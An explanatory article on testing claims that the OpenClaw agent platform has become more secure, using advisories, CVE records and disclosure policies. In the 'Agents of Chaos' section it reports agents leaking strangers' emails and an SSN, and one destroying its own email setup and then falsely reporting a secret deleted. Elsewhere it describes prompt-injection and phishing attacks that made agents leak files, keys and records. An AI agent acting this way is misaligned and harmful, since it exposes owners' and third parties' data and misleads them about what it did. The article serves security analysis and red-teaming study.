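# Checking an AI agent vendor's claim that its product has become more secure since launch

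## Agent platforms and the public records of their flaws

An AI agent platform is software that lets a language model act through tools such as a shell (a computer's command line), a web browser, files, and email or messaging accounts. The platform carries out some of the model's output as instructions, whereas text from a chatbot without tools has no effect until a person acts on it. Companies and volunteer projects that make these platforms often announce, some months after launch, that their product has become more secure. Outsiders can test such an announcement against public records, mainly the notices and databases in which software makers and security researchers describe individual flaws. OpenClaw, an open-source platform, has an unusually large record of this kind, which makes it a good example to study.

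### OpenClaw and what it can reach

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. It is a personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine and takes orders through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Willison (2026), a software developer, traced the title line of the project's README file through its version history and found Warelay on 24 November 2025, CLAWDIS from 3 December and Clawdbot only from 4 January 2026, although many accounts say it launched as Clawdbot. According to the maintainers' documentation, it became Moltbot on 27 January after Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, asked for a change on trademark grounds. It was renamed OpenClaw on 30 January. By 26 August its code repository had about 388,000 stars, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing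 it* (2026). Stars are bookmarks that users set, so they don't measure installations. The project's maintainers say that its security has improved since launch.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) traces how a message travels through the system. An adapter for the messaging app checks the sender against a list of allowed people and passes the message to the Gateway, the central program that authenticates connections and routes traffic between the other parts. The agent runtime then builds a prompt from stored instructions, earlier conversation and any installed skills, which are instruction files, many from third parties, that teach the agent a task. It sends the prompt to a language model, often on an outside company's servers. If the reply contains a tool call, the runtime either handles it directly, for instance by fetching a web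 page, or forwards it to a process on the user's machine, which checks the command against a list of permitted ones and runs it. Running the command in a sandbox, a container that isolates it, limits the damage it can do. Without a sandbox, it can reach the full file system and every running process.

The damage a flaw can do depends on what the owner has connected to the agent, which on these platforms tends to be a lot. A login bug in the Gateway exposes the mail account, the chat accounts, the files and the shell. Ristig and Hill (2026), in *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks*, write for IBM that a single leaked access token can lead to full control of the agent. Flaws can also be combined. Suwansathit and colleagues found three OpenClaw advisories, each rated moderate or high, that together let an attacker run code on the host without logging in.

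### Software flaws and prompt injection

Everything in that chain except the model is ordinary code with ordinary flaws, such as a missing check or a password prompt that allows endless guesses. Such a flaw is in particular lines of particular versions, and a programmer can fix it by changing those lines.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in content that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows the attacker's instructions. The model receives its owner's instructions and the attacker's text as one stream and has no reliable way to tell them apart. Unlike an ordinary software bug, this flaw can't be fixed by correcting a faulty line of code, so no version number marks the point after which a user is safe. Developers can lower the share of attacks that succeed and limit what a misled model can do.

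Public flaw records cover the software much better than they cover the model. Suwansathit and colleagues took 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026 and sorted them by the part of the system where the weakness lay. The Gateway had 121, the messaging adapters had 119, and the agent's context window, meaning all the text that the model processes in a session, had 11, or 2.3%. The project's reporting policy puts prompt injection out of scope unless the attack also gets past a boundary in the software, so most reports about it would never become advisories, and the 2.3% doesn't measure its share of the problem. Suwansathit and colleagues also warn that attacks on the context window happen at a layer above every control the software enforces.

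Some flaws involve both the model and the software around it. *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, an entry in the OSV database of flaws in open-source packages, describes an OpenClaw guard meant to stop the model from changing sensitive settings. The guard relied on a list that developers maintained by hand, and the list fell behind as the software gained new settings. A model under an attacker's influence could therefore have made unsafe changes that survived a restart. Repairing the guard fixes this flaw but doesn't make the model harder to mislead.

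Specialists mix up the categories too. Ristig and Hill present ClawJacked, a flaw that OpenClaw patched in February 2026, as a case of indirect prompt injection. But they describe malicious websites guessing their way into a copy of OpenClaw on the visitor's machine, which is a failure of access control. Anyone who counts flaws by type from secondary accounts will repeat errors like this one.

### From private report to database entry

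Someone who finds a flaw can report it privately to the maintainers, publish it at once, or keep quiet. The maintainers triage a private report, deciding whether the behaviour is a flaw at all, given what the product promises, and how serious it is. They then write a fix, choose when to release it, and choose whether to publish an advisory, a public notice that describes one flaw, the affected versions and the fix. OpenClaw publishes its advisories through GitHub, which hosts its code, and each one has a GitHub Security Advisory identifier, or GHSA. An advisory may also have a CVE number.

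A CVE record is an entry in the shared international catalogue of publicly known software flaws, and a product's maintainers do not always decide whether a flaw gets one. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which include software makers, open-source foundations, research firms, bug bounty companies and national response teams, assign the numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) gives the first opportunity to assign to the CNA whose remit best fits the product, often the maker itself. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines, or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body must judge whether a vulnerability exists and, if it does, direct another CNA to number it. MITRE, the US non-profit that serves as the programme's secretariat, is also the assigner of last resort and accepts requests directly from the discoverer when the maker is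 unwilling to ask for a number or cannot be reached.

The CVE rules favor assigning a number to a reported vulnerability, which is a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A CNA should normally accept a maker's finding that its product has a vulnerability, and should assign a number when it cannot reach a clear decision. It may not refuse merely because the product is an AI system. A maker who disagrees can dispute the record. According to MITRE, disputes are more common after publication than before, for instance where the maker had no process for handling security reports.

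Every CVE record then goes into the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by NIST, the US standards institute. NIST used to aim to analyse every record and add its own severity score, but it dropped that goal on 15 April 2026, after submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. It still lists every record, but it puts those that do not meet its new criteria in a "lowest priority" group with no immediate analysis scheduled, and it no longer routinely scores flaws that the CNA has already scored (NIST, 2026). eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) lists the groups that keep priority: software in US federal systems, software that counts as critical under a presidential order, and anything in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list by the US cybersecurity agency CISA of flaws that attackers have used. A personal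 assistant that hobbyists run at home can easily fall outside all of these groups.

### Reading CVE-2026-41335

The record for CVE-2026-41335, a minor OpenClaw flaw, has nearly every field filled in. The official entry is the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-41335* (2026). GCVE's *CVE-2026-41335* (2026), a page in a European vulnerability database, shows that entry beside copies and related notices from other sources for easy comparison.

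In OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.31, data that the control interface loaded at startup disclosed the software's version and the assistant's identifiers. This information could help an outsider plan an attack, but disclosing it does no direct harm.

A CVSS score rates a flaw's technical severity from 0 to 10. This record has two scores, 5.3 under version 3.1 of the scoring system and 6.9 under version 4.0. Both are based on the same assessment, that anyone on the network could exploit the flaw without an account or any action by a user, and that the result would be a small loss of confidentiality. The scores differ because the formula changed. A chart of average severity that switches versions partway through would therefore make flaws appear to have become more severe when they had not.

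Severity ratings for CVE-2026-41335 also differ. The maintainers rated it "low" in a triage note in the project's own advisory, while GitHub's database lists the same advisory as "moderate". Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, covered it in a notice with 52 other OpenClaw advisories and rated them "high" as a group. The NVD's *CVE-2026-41335 Detail* (2026) gives no CVSS 4.0 score from NIST, and the 6.9 it shows comes from the assigner, a private company.

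That company is VulnCheck, a security firm and a CNA. The assigner field matters because the assigner writes the description and, in this case, also chose the scores and the weakness type. Weakness types come from the CWE, a standard list of kinds of flaws. VulnCheck chose CWE-497, exposure of sensitive system information, while the project's advisory on GitHub has CWE-200, a broader category for exposed information. Neither is wrong, but a count by weakness type will categorize this flaw differently depending on which database supplied the data.

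On 25 April 2026, CISA entered "none" for exploitation, meaning that as of that day it knew of no attacks and no public demonstration code. GCVE adds an EPSS figure, a statistical forecast of the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. On 13 June it was about 0.04%.

The patch link is the most useful field for a sceptic, because anyone who can read the code can follow it to see exactly what changed and check that later versions still contain the fix.

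The dates need more care than anything else in the record. Those below come from the official entry and the copies on GCVE's page.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March | A developer commits the fix |
| 31 March | The maintainers' advisory becomes public |
| 3 April | GitHub reviews the advisory and lists it in its wider database |
| 20 April | VulnCheck reserves a CVE number |
| 23 April | VulnCheck publishes the CVE record, and the NVD lists it 19 minutes later |
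| 24 April | GitHub's database takes in the CVE record as a second, separate advisory |
| 25 April | CISA adds its exploitation assessment |
| 28 April | The NVD marks its entry as analysed |
| 4 May | GitHub withdraws the second advisory as a duplicate |

The date the reporter told the maintainers is missing, so outsiders can't work out how long the fix took. The "reserved" date can't serve as the starting point because it falls three weeks after the fix. The advisory was public for 23 days before the CVE record existed. Ristig and Hill note that most patch-management tools and compliance systems find flaws by CVE number, so an administrator who relied on such a tool probably would not have been alerted during that time. For ten days in late April and early May, anyone simply counting GitHub's entries would have counted this one OpenClaw flaw as two.

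### Who needs the records

The people with most reason to check a vendor's claim are usually outside this process. A company choosing an agent platform wants to know whether the early security problems are over, and its administrators need to know which version is safe to run. An insurer has to price the risk, and a journalist has to decide whether to repeat the claim. Regulators also have reason to check. In March 2026 Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw in state agencies and state-owned companies on security grounds, and lifting such restrictions would call for evidence of improvement.

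These records contain only what someone chose to publish. A researcher chose to report the flaw, and the maintainers chose to write an advisory when they could have fixed it without public notice. The CVE Program imposes no disclosure policy. Its rules bind only CNAs, and they recommend but don't require publication when a flaw could do significant harm or when other people need to act. An unannounced fix to OpenClaw would at least leave a change in the public code that somebody could find. A company that runs its agent on its own servers can fix a flaw without asking customers to install anything, and leave nothing that an outsider could look up.

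## Restating the vendor's claim so that it can be checked

The claim that a product "has become more secure" is too vague for any record to contradict, so an outsider has to break it into statements that could turn out to be false. Steinberger's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, which OpenClaw published on 30 April 2026, is a good text to practise on. It makes several kinds of claim and gives figures for some of them.

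### Five kinds of claim

| Kind | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Work done | "We fixed 40 flaws" | A fix that never reached a release, covers only part of the flaw, or disappears in a later version |
| Outcome | "Fewer reports are coming in" | Monthly counts that are flat or rising, or a fall that began when the reporting rules changed |
| Design | "We made the core smaller" | A core with as much code, or as many outside packages, as before |
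| Comparison | "Safer than last year" or "safer than closed products" | An attack that fails against the older version or the rival and works against this one |
| Certification | "An independent firm audited us" | An audit of a different version or component, or one that has expired |

Claims about security work are the easiest to check, but they are the weakest evidence that a product has become more secure. Steinberger lists fixes to authentication, sandbox bypasses and mistakes in the approval step, and anyone can look for them in the public code. But a team that fixes 40 flaws may have added 60 in the same months. Steinberger also claims an outcome, that the number of incoming reports "has dropped significantly". He credits the hardening but gives no monthly figures, and reports would also drop if fewer people were looking for flaws.

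On design, he claims that the maintainers "shrank the core" by moving functions into plugins, which leaves a smaller attack surface. The size of the core can be measured, but the benefit depends on which plugins a user installs. According to OpenClaw's *Security Policy*, plugins run in the same process as the Gateway, with the same privileges, so a flaw in an installed plugin can do as much damage as a flaw in the core. Someone who installs every plugin that used to be built in therefore gains little from the smaller core.

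Steinberger also writes that being open is why the project got safer quickly. Testing that would require a similar closed product with a comparable record, and he names none. He doesn't claim any certification. He thanks NVIDIA, Microsoft, Tencent and others for their help, but that help isn't an outside assessment of the result.

### The limit on any such test

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that observation can show a system to be insecure but never secure. For example, a theft from a bank account can show that its password did not keep it safe. No observation can show that a password will keep an account safe, because the protection has to last into the future, and an account that nobody has robbed may still be robbed later.

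So no observation can refute a claim that some measure is *necessary* for security. To refute "an agent without a sandbox is insecure", a critic would have to show that some agent without one is secure, which nobody can observe. But a claim that a measure is *sufficient* can be refuted. For example, "the sandbox keeps the agent's commands away from the owner's files" is false if even one command reaches those files.

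Vendors more often claim improvement, and Herley considers that too. The claim that a measure X improves security can be tested by comparing how often users who adopt X come to harm with how often other users do. If the adopters do better, the evidence supports the claim, and if they do worse, it contradicts it. If the two groups do equally well, a defender of X can always explain the result away. X may be a backup that matters only when the main defence fails, as lifeboats matter only when the ship sinks. Attackers may have found an easier way in. Or the attack may be too rare for a difference to show up. If it hits one user in a million each year, detecting an effect could take millions of users and several years. Since nobody can measure security directly either, accepting such explanations every time means that equal results can never refute the claim.

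Herley's partial remedy is to name, in advance, the conditions under which X should make a visible difference. The claim then fails if

Outcome(X | conditions) ≈ Outcome(not X | conditions).

The conditions have to be recognisable when they occur. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" does not work, because someone can always say that the attacker was not motivated enough.

A tester can partly check the claim "more secure than before" by comparing the new version (X) with the old version ("not X"). For open-source software, the tester can usually still get the old version and run the same attack on both under the same conditions. This is more controlled than comparing real harm over time, when the attackers and users will have changed as well as the software. The tests can show that an attack that worked on the January version fails on the June version, or that the June version allows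 an attack the January version blocked. They can't show how either version would handle attacks that nobody tried.

### Version, date, settings and attacker

For an agent platform, the conditions that matter most are the version, the date, the settings and the type of attacker. For example, according to OSV's OpenClaw advisory *GHSA-gfg9-5357-hv4c*, versions up to 2026.4.14 didn't check where certain audio files came from before attaching them to a web chat, so someone who misled the model could have read such files from the host machine. Version 2026.4.15 has the check. A vendor could therefore restate "File handling is safer" as a claim that anyone with both versions can test, such as "An attacker who controls text that the agent reads can't make version 2026.4.15 attach audio files from outside the permitted folders, which worked in 2026.4.14."

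The date matters because the same OpenClaw release can behave differently with a different language model. The maintainers warn in the policy that weaker models are generally easier to mislead.

Settings matter even more. OpenClaw can run commands in a sandbox, but that option is off by default. Under the default for a single owner, commands also run on the host without approval prompts, which OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes as intentional. So a claim that is true of OpenClaw with its protections on may be false of the copy most people install. Defaults also don't always get stricter. Maintainers told GitHub in an interview that tighter restrictions on the agent's workspace brought complaints from users, while looser ones risked security incidents. A comparison of two versions should therefore list the defaults of each.

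The attacker could be a stranger on the internet, a website the owner visits, the sender of an email the agent reads, a member of a group chat, the author of a plugin, or a colleague with a login. In its trust model, a vendor states which of these the product trusts. OpenClaw trusts anyone who has logged in to the Gateway and any plugin the owner has installed. Everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use tools, so the maintainers advise people who distrust one another to run separate Gateways.

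Steinberger writes in the April post that most of the hardening "targets multi-user threats most users never hit". Much of that work is therefore irrelevant to a person who runs OpenClaw alone at home. A company whose staff share an agent benefits more, but it can't treat the result as protection against a hostile employee, because the trust model rules that use out.

### The figures in the April post

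Steinberger reports that GitHub showed 1,309 security advisories since 10 January. These were mostly private reports, since the maintainers had published only 535. They had closed 746 as invalid, which leaves 1,309 − 535 − 746 = 28 undecided. They published about 42% of the 1,281 reports they had decided. He also gives figures for reports rated "critical", and subtracting those from the totals gives the figures for all other reports.

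| Reports | Total | Published | Closed as invalid | Undecided | Published, as share of decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 109 | 14 | 95 | 0 | 13% |
| All others | 1,200 | 521 | 651 | 28 | 44% |
| All | 1,309 | 535 | 746 | 28 | 42% |

The published total of 535 acknowledged flaws in 110 days is plausible, since Suwansathit and colleagues collected 470 advisories from a shorter period. It is also large, at nearly five a day. These figures cannot show whether the product has become more secure, because they cover a single period and there is no earlier one to compare.

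Steinberger concludes that the closer a report is to "critical", the more likely it is to be nonsense. Critical reports fared much worse than the rest, but he gives no separate figures for "high" or "moderate" reports, so his data don't show whether the share of bogus reports rises steadily with severity. Part of the difference may also come from relabelling. Reporters have to propose a severity when they file. If the maintainers confirm a flaw and lower its rating from critical to high, it leaves the critical group, while a bogus report can keep its original rating when they close it. The 13% would then understate how often reports filed as critical contained something real.

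### What the maintainers count as invalid

"Invalid" suggests "untrue", and many of the reports probably were untrue. Steinberger quotes some of them, such as "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE" (remote code execution, an attacker running programs on someone else's machine), but the product is meant to run commands. According to *not a security issue* (2026), ISC, which maintains widely used internet name-server software, reported an 89% false-positive rate on one platform, so OpenClaw's 58% is unremarkable by comparison.

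But the maintainers judge reports against a file in the code repository, SECURITY.md, and under that file they may also close

- a report of real behaviour that the trust model permits, such as an installed plugin reading private files;
- a report without steps to reproduce the problem or evidence of its impact;
- a later duplicate of a report they already have;
- a report of a weakness they regard as "hardening", which they may repair anyway.

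A duplicate of a real flaw and a misunderstanding of the product could both be among the 746, and Steinberger gives no breakdown.

The rules also changed while the reports were coming in. OpenClaw's *Security Policy* for version 2026.2.12 listed three exclusions: exposing the software to the public internet, using it in ways that the documentation advises against, and prompt injection. OpenClaw's *Security Policy* for version 2026.2.22 added two more: reports about mutually hostile operators on one Gateway and reports that need write access to the owner's own files. A later, undated copy has 18 exclusions, but it narrows the one for prompt injection by making an exception for attacks that also get past a boundary in the software. A count of "invalid" reports over this period therefore mixes different standards, and most of the changes favoured OpenClaw by giving it more grounds to reject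 a report.

There were good reasons to write the rules down, since people who file reports need to know what the product promises, and maintainers who face a dozen reports a day can't argue each one from scratch. A written policy can also affect which reports arrive. *not a security issue* describes an automated search of the code of curl, a common file-transfer tool, in which the search software read the project's policy and filed the findings that the policy excluded as quality bugs. The search produced less noise than comparable searches of projects without a policy. If reporters to OpenClaw use similar tools, a longer list of exclusions would reduce incoming reports without any change to the software.

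An outsider should therefore compare the exclusions with their own intended use. Many of the reports that OpenClaw's maintainers correctly closed still matter to a company that plans to put one agent in a chat channel for 200 employees.

### Checking the closed reports

The direct test is to read a sample of the rejected reports. GitHub shows a closed private report only to the maintainers and others with access, such as the reporter, so an outsider has to ask to see it. An insurer or a large customer can make access a condition of doing business, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. With OpenClaw's numbers, it would make sense to read all 95 rejected critical reports and a random 100 of the other 651. The outsider should draw the random sample from a full list of identifiers, so that the vendor can't choose reports that favor it.

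Two people should then sort the reports separately. Some will describe things that the software doesn't do, some behaviour that the trust model allows, and some will be duplicates or too thin to judge. The number to watch is the remainder, real flaws under the project's own rules. If the random 100 contain none, the reader can be about 95% confident that such flaws make up no more than 3% of the 651, or roughly 20 reports. (The shortcut is to divide three by the sample size.)

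Most outsiders will not get access, but they can ask for a count of closed reports by reason, which discloses no flaw, and look for disputes that reporters have made public. Gong (2026) published one, *OpenClaw MEDIA*, on the Full Disclosure mailing list. He reported on 21 March that an ordinary member of a group chat, with no login to the Gateway, could get the agent to send back private files from the host, including the key to the owner's account with a model provider. He says this worked even when the owner had denied the agent every tool. The founder committed a fix the next day and released it on 23 March, and the project closed the report as "not a vulnerability, out of scope". Gong says nobody told him about the fix and he found out when the problem no longer occurred in the new version.

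In a dispute like this one, it helps to check whether the code changed soon after the report and which policy was in force. Gong gives the identifier of the change, so a reader can look it up. The policy for version 2026.2.22 excluded prompt injection outright, and the closure fits that wording. The closure is hard to defend under the later wording if Gong is right that the attack bypassed the owner's permissions.

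The third check is whether the maintainers accepted a similar report, and they did. The audio-file advisory from April also describes a misled model sending out files from the host, with a narrower impact. In that advisory, the maintainers called the missing check the flaw and prompt injection the "delivery mechanism". They could answer that in Gong's case the check existed and only the list of permitted folders was too broad, but that difference matters little to the owner of the leaked key.

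Gong's account gives one side of the dispute, and people who accept a rejection rarely write to mailing lists about it. Published disputes can show that some reports marked "invalid" led to repairs, but not how many.

### The "Agents of Chaos" dispute

The best-known dispute about OpenClaw's security is over settings and attackers. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2026 test of six OpenClaw agents, four running on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine and email account, and access to Discord, a group-chat service. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents and found at least ten significant security breaches.

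Several incidents involved people who did not own the agent. One researcher complained about a lost message, claimed to be short of time, and received a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, followed by the text of nine. Another agent refused a direct request for a social security number but forwarded the whole email, which contained that number and a bank account number. On another occasion, the agent that gave out the 124 emails wiped its own email setup to protect a secret that a non-owner had sent it, because it had no tool for deleting a single message. It reported the secret deleted, although the message was still on the mail provider's server. Some attacks failed. For instance, two agents refused to hand over their configuration files.

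In the April post, Steinberger replies that the researchers gave the agents administrator rights, disabled guardrails and used no sandboxing, yet presented the results as "what users get out of the box". He adds that OpenClaw is for one trusted person per agent, and that the paper has since acknowledged the disabled guardrails but the headlines have not. Tangermann's article on the study for the news site Futurism, *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster*, mentions none of these conditions in its title.

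*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) states in its revised version that the setup ignored OpenClaw's security recommendations and that, contrary to the defaults, the agents had unrestricted shell access, in some cases with administrator rights, and no limits on tool use. The original version did not disclose this, and its abstract referred to "realistic deployment settings", so Steinberger had a fair complaint. However, the original did say that the study was not meant to criticise an unfinished product or estimate failure rates.

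His list of missing safeguards is less convincing. Each agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, and running without OpenClaw's own sandbox is the default. The default for shell access is less clear. Shapira and colleagues describe their setup as a departure from the February defaults, but the project's trust-model page, as it stood in September, lists full command access without prompts as the default for a single owner. The default may have changed in between, which is another reason to specify the version.

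More importantly, the missing safeguards don't explain the email leaks. An agent that manages a mailbox has to be able to read the mail, whether or not a sandbox isolates its commands. The rule of one trusted person per agent would have prevented those leaks. That part of the reply is sound, because the researchers let strangers talk to the agents, which the documentation warns against.

But the advice not to share an agent doesn't cover everyone who can reach it, because strangers can still email its owner. Varonis, a data security company, connected an OpenClaw agent to a Gmail inbox full of invented company data and sent it a phishing email, according to The Next Web's *Researchers tricked an OpenClaw AI agent into leaking AWS keys*. The agent caught fake gift-card links but gave cloud credentials and 247 customers' records to a sender posing as a colleague.

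*Agents of Chaos* can't confirm or refute the claim that OpenClaw has improved, because it covers one short period. The researchers also upgraded OpenClaw partway through, on 10 February. The paper's cases would still make a good test of the claim. A tester could repeat them on the February version and on a current one, each with the researchers' settings and again with the defaults. All four runs would need to use the same language model, since a newer model alone could change the results.

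## Assembling the record of advisories and CVEs

The 535 published advisories in Steinberger's April post are the project's own count. An outsider can check a number like that by building a separate list with one row for each flaw. The same flaw often appears in several databases under different names, dates and scores, so most of the work is cleaning. The steps are:

1. Write down every name the product has had, and the names of its add-ons.
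2. Download the project's own advisories, the product's entries in the GitHub Advisory Database, and its records in the CVE list.
3. Match each GHSA identifier with its CVE number, if it has one.
4. Remove duplicates and withdrawn or rejected entries.
5. Add the first affected version, the fixed version and the dates.
6. Save a dated copy of everything.

For many hosted products the second step finds nothing. For OpenClaw, other people have already automated part of the work. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) describes a tracker that Jerry Gamblin, a security engineer, built using OpenClaw. Every hour it collects advisories from the project's page and GitHub's database, looks up the matching CVE records, and marks the advisories that have none. Gamblin later added information on fixed versions because researchers pointed out that people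 could mistake a count of advisories for a count of unpatched flaws.

A tracker like this is a good place to start, but its totals need checking. CNB's *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026) is a copy, on a code-hosting site, of the tracker as it stood on the morning of 11 March. The heading of its main table gives 11 published CVEs, but the table has 81 rows.

### Names

Records often keep an old product name. CVE-2026-24763 came out on 2 February, after the project had become OpenClaw, but its vendor and product fields both contain "clawdbot". A search of those fields for "openclaw" would miss it. Gamblin searches for openclaw, clawdbot, moltbot, clawhub (the project's registry of skills) and the two names the software has had on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

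Anyone assembling the record has to decide whether to count flaws in add-ons. Radical Notion, a site that compiles vulnerability data, groups OpenClaw's CVEs under product names that include the skills registry and two spellings of a Windows component. CVE-2026-28474 lists OpenClaw as the vendor but a chat plugin, nextcloud-talk, as the product. Either choice is defensible if it stays the same for the whole period. But the maintainers have been moving functions out of the core and into plugins, so a count that excludes plugins could fall even if no flaws were removed. Including add-ons and marking them in a separate column is safer.

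### The three lists

Maintainers publish advisories on a page in the project's own repository. GitHub staff then consider each one for inclusion in the wider GitHub Advisory Database, according to GitHub's *About global security advisories*. Because this takes time, Gamblin's tracker also covers advisories that are on the project's page but not yet in the database. The project's page should be the base list, since it is usually the earliest and most complete.

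The wider database contains reviewed and unreviewed advisories. For a reviewed one, GitHub's staff have checked that the flaw is valid and linked it to a particular package. GitHub imports unreviewed ones automatically from the NVD without checking them. An outsider who collects only reviewed entries will therefore miss some flaws. It is better to collect both kinds and then clean up the extra duplicates that the unreviewed ones add.

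*Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports that GitHub had reviewed 23,563 of the 288,604 advisories collected in August 2025, about 8%. Gooding also cites a 2024 estimate from the University of California, Irvine, that GitHub would need about 95 years to clear the queue at its pace then. Both figures make the problem look worse than it is for a product like OpenClaw, which is on npm, a registry that GitHub supports. The NVD feed covers all kinds of software, and GitHub reviews only packages from supported registries, so much of the queue will never get a review and doesn't need one. Segal and colleagues also found that advisories that start on a project's own page are reviewed sooner than those that arrive through the NVD.

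The third list is the CVE list, which anyone can download in full. It is a better source than the NVD for this step because the NVD copies it. It can also contain flaws the project never announced, since an outside CNA can assign a CVE number to a flaw without the maintainers' help. The final table should include every flaw in any of the three lists.

### The 170 advisories without CVE numbers

By early March 2026, most OpenClaw advisories had no CVE number. VulnCheck, the company that later numbered CVE-2026-41335, tried to change that by calling "DIBS" on 170 advisories in a CVE Program working group. This is an informal signal among CNAs that one of them intends to look at a flaw and perhaps number it. Caitlin Condon, VulnCheck's vice president of research, said clients were interested in these flaws and the company wanted them numbered before attackers used them.

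Gooding reports that VulnCheck had already written to two OpenClaw maintainers. One didn't answer, and the other replied, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks." MITRE also objected, on procedural grounds. Its representative wrote that DIBS is for a specific vulnerability that meets the programme's criteria, and that a supplier's having many advisories doesn't entitle anyone to use it to claim the whole supplier. VulnCheck accepted that a mass request was probably the wrong format.

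The refusal set off an argument among security professionals about whether CVE numbers matter. Josh Bressers of the security company Anchore thought MITRE was being pedantic when somebody was offering to do the work. Alexandre Dulaunoy, who leads security research at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, asked why anyone needs a CVE number for a flaw that already has a documented, public GHSA. Leonardo Lanzi of the Italian academic network's response team said that one central catalogue is a single point of failure. Bressers agreed that the field may eventually move away from CVE numbers, but said that many organisations still disregard any flaw without one.

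Dulaunoy has the better case if the goal is only to count flaws, because the advisory has the same information and appears earlier, but Bressers has the better case for people who have to patch machines, since most scanning tools look for CVE numbers.

VulnCheck reserved CVE-2026-28475 on 27 February and published it on 5 March (GCVE, 2026). The copy of Gamblin's tracker lists 81 CVEs, 46 of them published that day. The number of OpenClaw CVEs therefore depends partly on how much a private company and its customers care about the product. An outsider should record who assigned each CVE, to see whether a jump or drop in the count comes from one organisation.

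### Matching and removing duplicates

CVE records for OpenClaw usually link to the advisory, so most of the matching is mechanical. Where that link is missing, the two entries can be matched by their patch links, because entries that point to the same code change almost certainly describe the same flaw. GitHub assigns the characters in GHSA identifiers at random, so there is no numerical sequence in which a gap would reveal an advisory that the maintainers never published.

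Titles are a poor guide to whether two entries describe the same flaw. In the tracker, CVE-2026-27009 and CVE-2026-27485 have the same title, about a script injection in the control interface. But the second has the weakness type for following symbolic links, a file-system problem, so its title is probably a mistake and the flaws are probably different. Conversely, CVE-2026-28464 and CVE-2026-28475 have different titles, but both concern timing differences that could help an attacker guess the same kind of secret token. Version 2026.2.12 fixed one and version 2026.2.13 the other, and their scores in the tracker are 8.2 and 6.3. They could be two flaws, one flaw that needed a second repair, or one flaw that got two numbers, and finding out which requires reading the code changes.

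A list of OpenClaw flaws from Corgea, a company that sells code-scanning tools, is incomplete and includes some flaws twice. It stops at 100 entries, although OpenClaw has several hundred flaws. Eight of the 100 have titles that begin "Duplicate Advisory", and the original of each is also on the list. A ninth pair, both under CVE-2026-32846, seems to be one flaw under two titles. Three entries are rated critical, but one is a duplicate, so there are only two critical flaws on the list. CVE-2026-34426 also appears twice, but its two titles describe different flaws, so removing every entry that repeats a CVE number would delete a separate flaw.

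These duplicates probably arose the same way as the one for CVE-2026-41335, when GitHub's database imported a late CVE record as a new advisory. CVE records can also be marked "rejected", for example because they duplicate another record or the requester withdrew them. NIST's *Vulnerability Status* explains that these records stay on the list so that people know the number is invalid. Rejected records should be left out of the count but kept in the archive.

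### Versions and dates

The record nearly always includes the fixed version but often lacks the first affected version. For CVE-2026-28475, the field contains "0", which marks every version before the fix as affected but may only mean that nobody looked for the version that introduced the flaw. Nine of the 81 titles in the tracker include a starting version, such as 2026.1.5. For the others, an outsider can trace the repaired lines back through the project's version history. This is slow, but without it nobody can tell whether a flaw found in June was new or had been there since launch.

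Each row needs at least three dates: the release of the fix, the publication of the advisory and the publication of the CVE record. Segal and colleagues took the first from deps.dev, a public index of software packages, and GitHub's own data supplies most of the others. The gaps between the dates can be long. OpenClaw, whose version numbers are dates, fixed CVE-2026-28475 in version 2026.2.13. The flaw became public on 15 February, and the CVE record appeared 18 days later, on 5 March. The gap in GCVE is longer for CVE-2026-41404 and longer still for CVE-2026-53825.

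| CVE | Fixed in version | CVE record published | Days after the version's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-28475 | 2026.2.13 | 5 March | 20 |
| CVE-2026-41335 | 2026.3.31 | 23 April | 23 |
| CVE-2026-41404 | 2026.3.31 | 28 April | 28 |
| CVE-2026-53825 | 2026.4.7 | 12 June | 66 |

The delay varies a lot across these four records, but four are too few to establish that it is growing. Eylam Milner, co-founder of a company that assigns CVE numbers, told IT Pro (*CISA's CVE program shake-up*, 2026) that some flaws get a number almost immediately and others take weeks or months, depending on who assigns it.

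The choice of date can change the result completely. Nearly all of the 46 CVEs dated 5 March have a fixed version in their titles, and all of those versions fall between 2026.2.1 and 2026.2.15. A monthly chart by CVE date would show a spike in March, but a chart by fix date would place the same flaws in the first half of February. The fix's release date is better for most purposes because it shows when the product changed rather than when the CVE paperwork was finished.

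Delays also make the latest weeks of a CVE chart show too few flaws, because some recently fixed flaws don't have CVE records yet. With a delay like the 66 days in the table, even the last two months of the chart are unreliable.

### Why the totals disagree

Published totals for OpenClaw vary by a factor of more than a hundred, mostly because they count different things. The lowest comes from *openclaw CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* (2026), a page of CVE counts from the security company AKAOMA.

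| Date in 2026 | Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February | 5 | CVE records | AKAOMA |
| 16 February | 73 | Advisories since 31 January | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| 28 February | 223 | Advisories since 31 January | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| 10 March | 255 | Advisories on the project's page | Gooding |
| 11 March | 81 | CVE records (rows in the table) | CNB |
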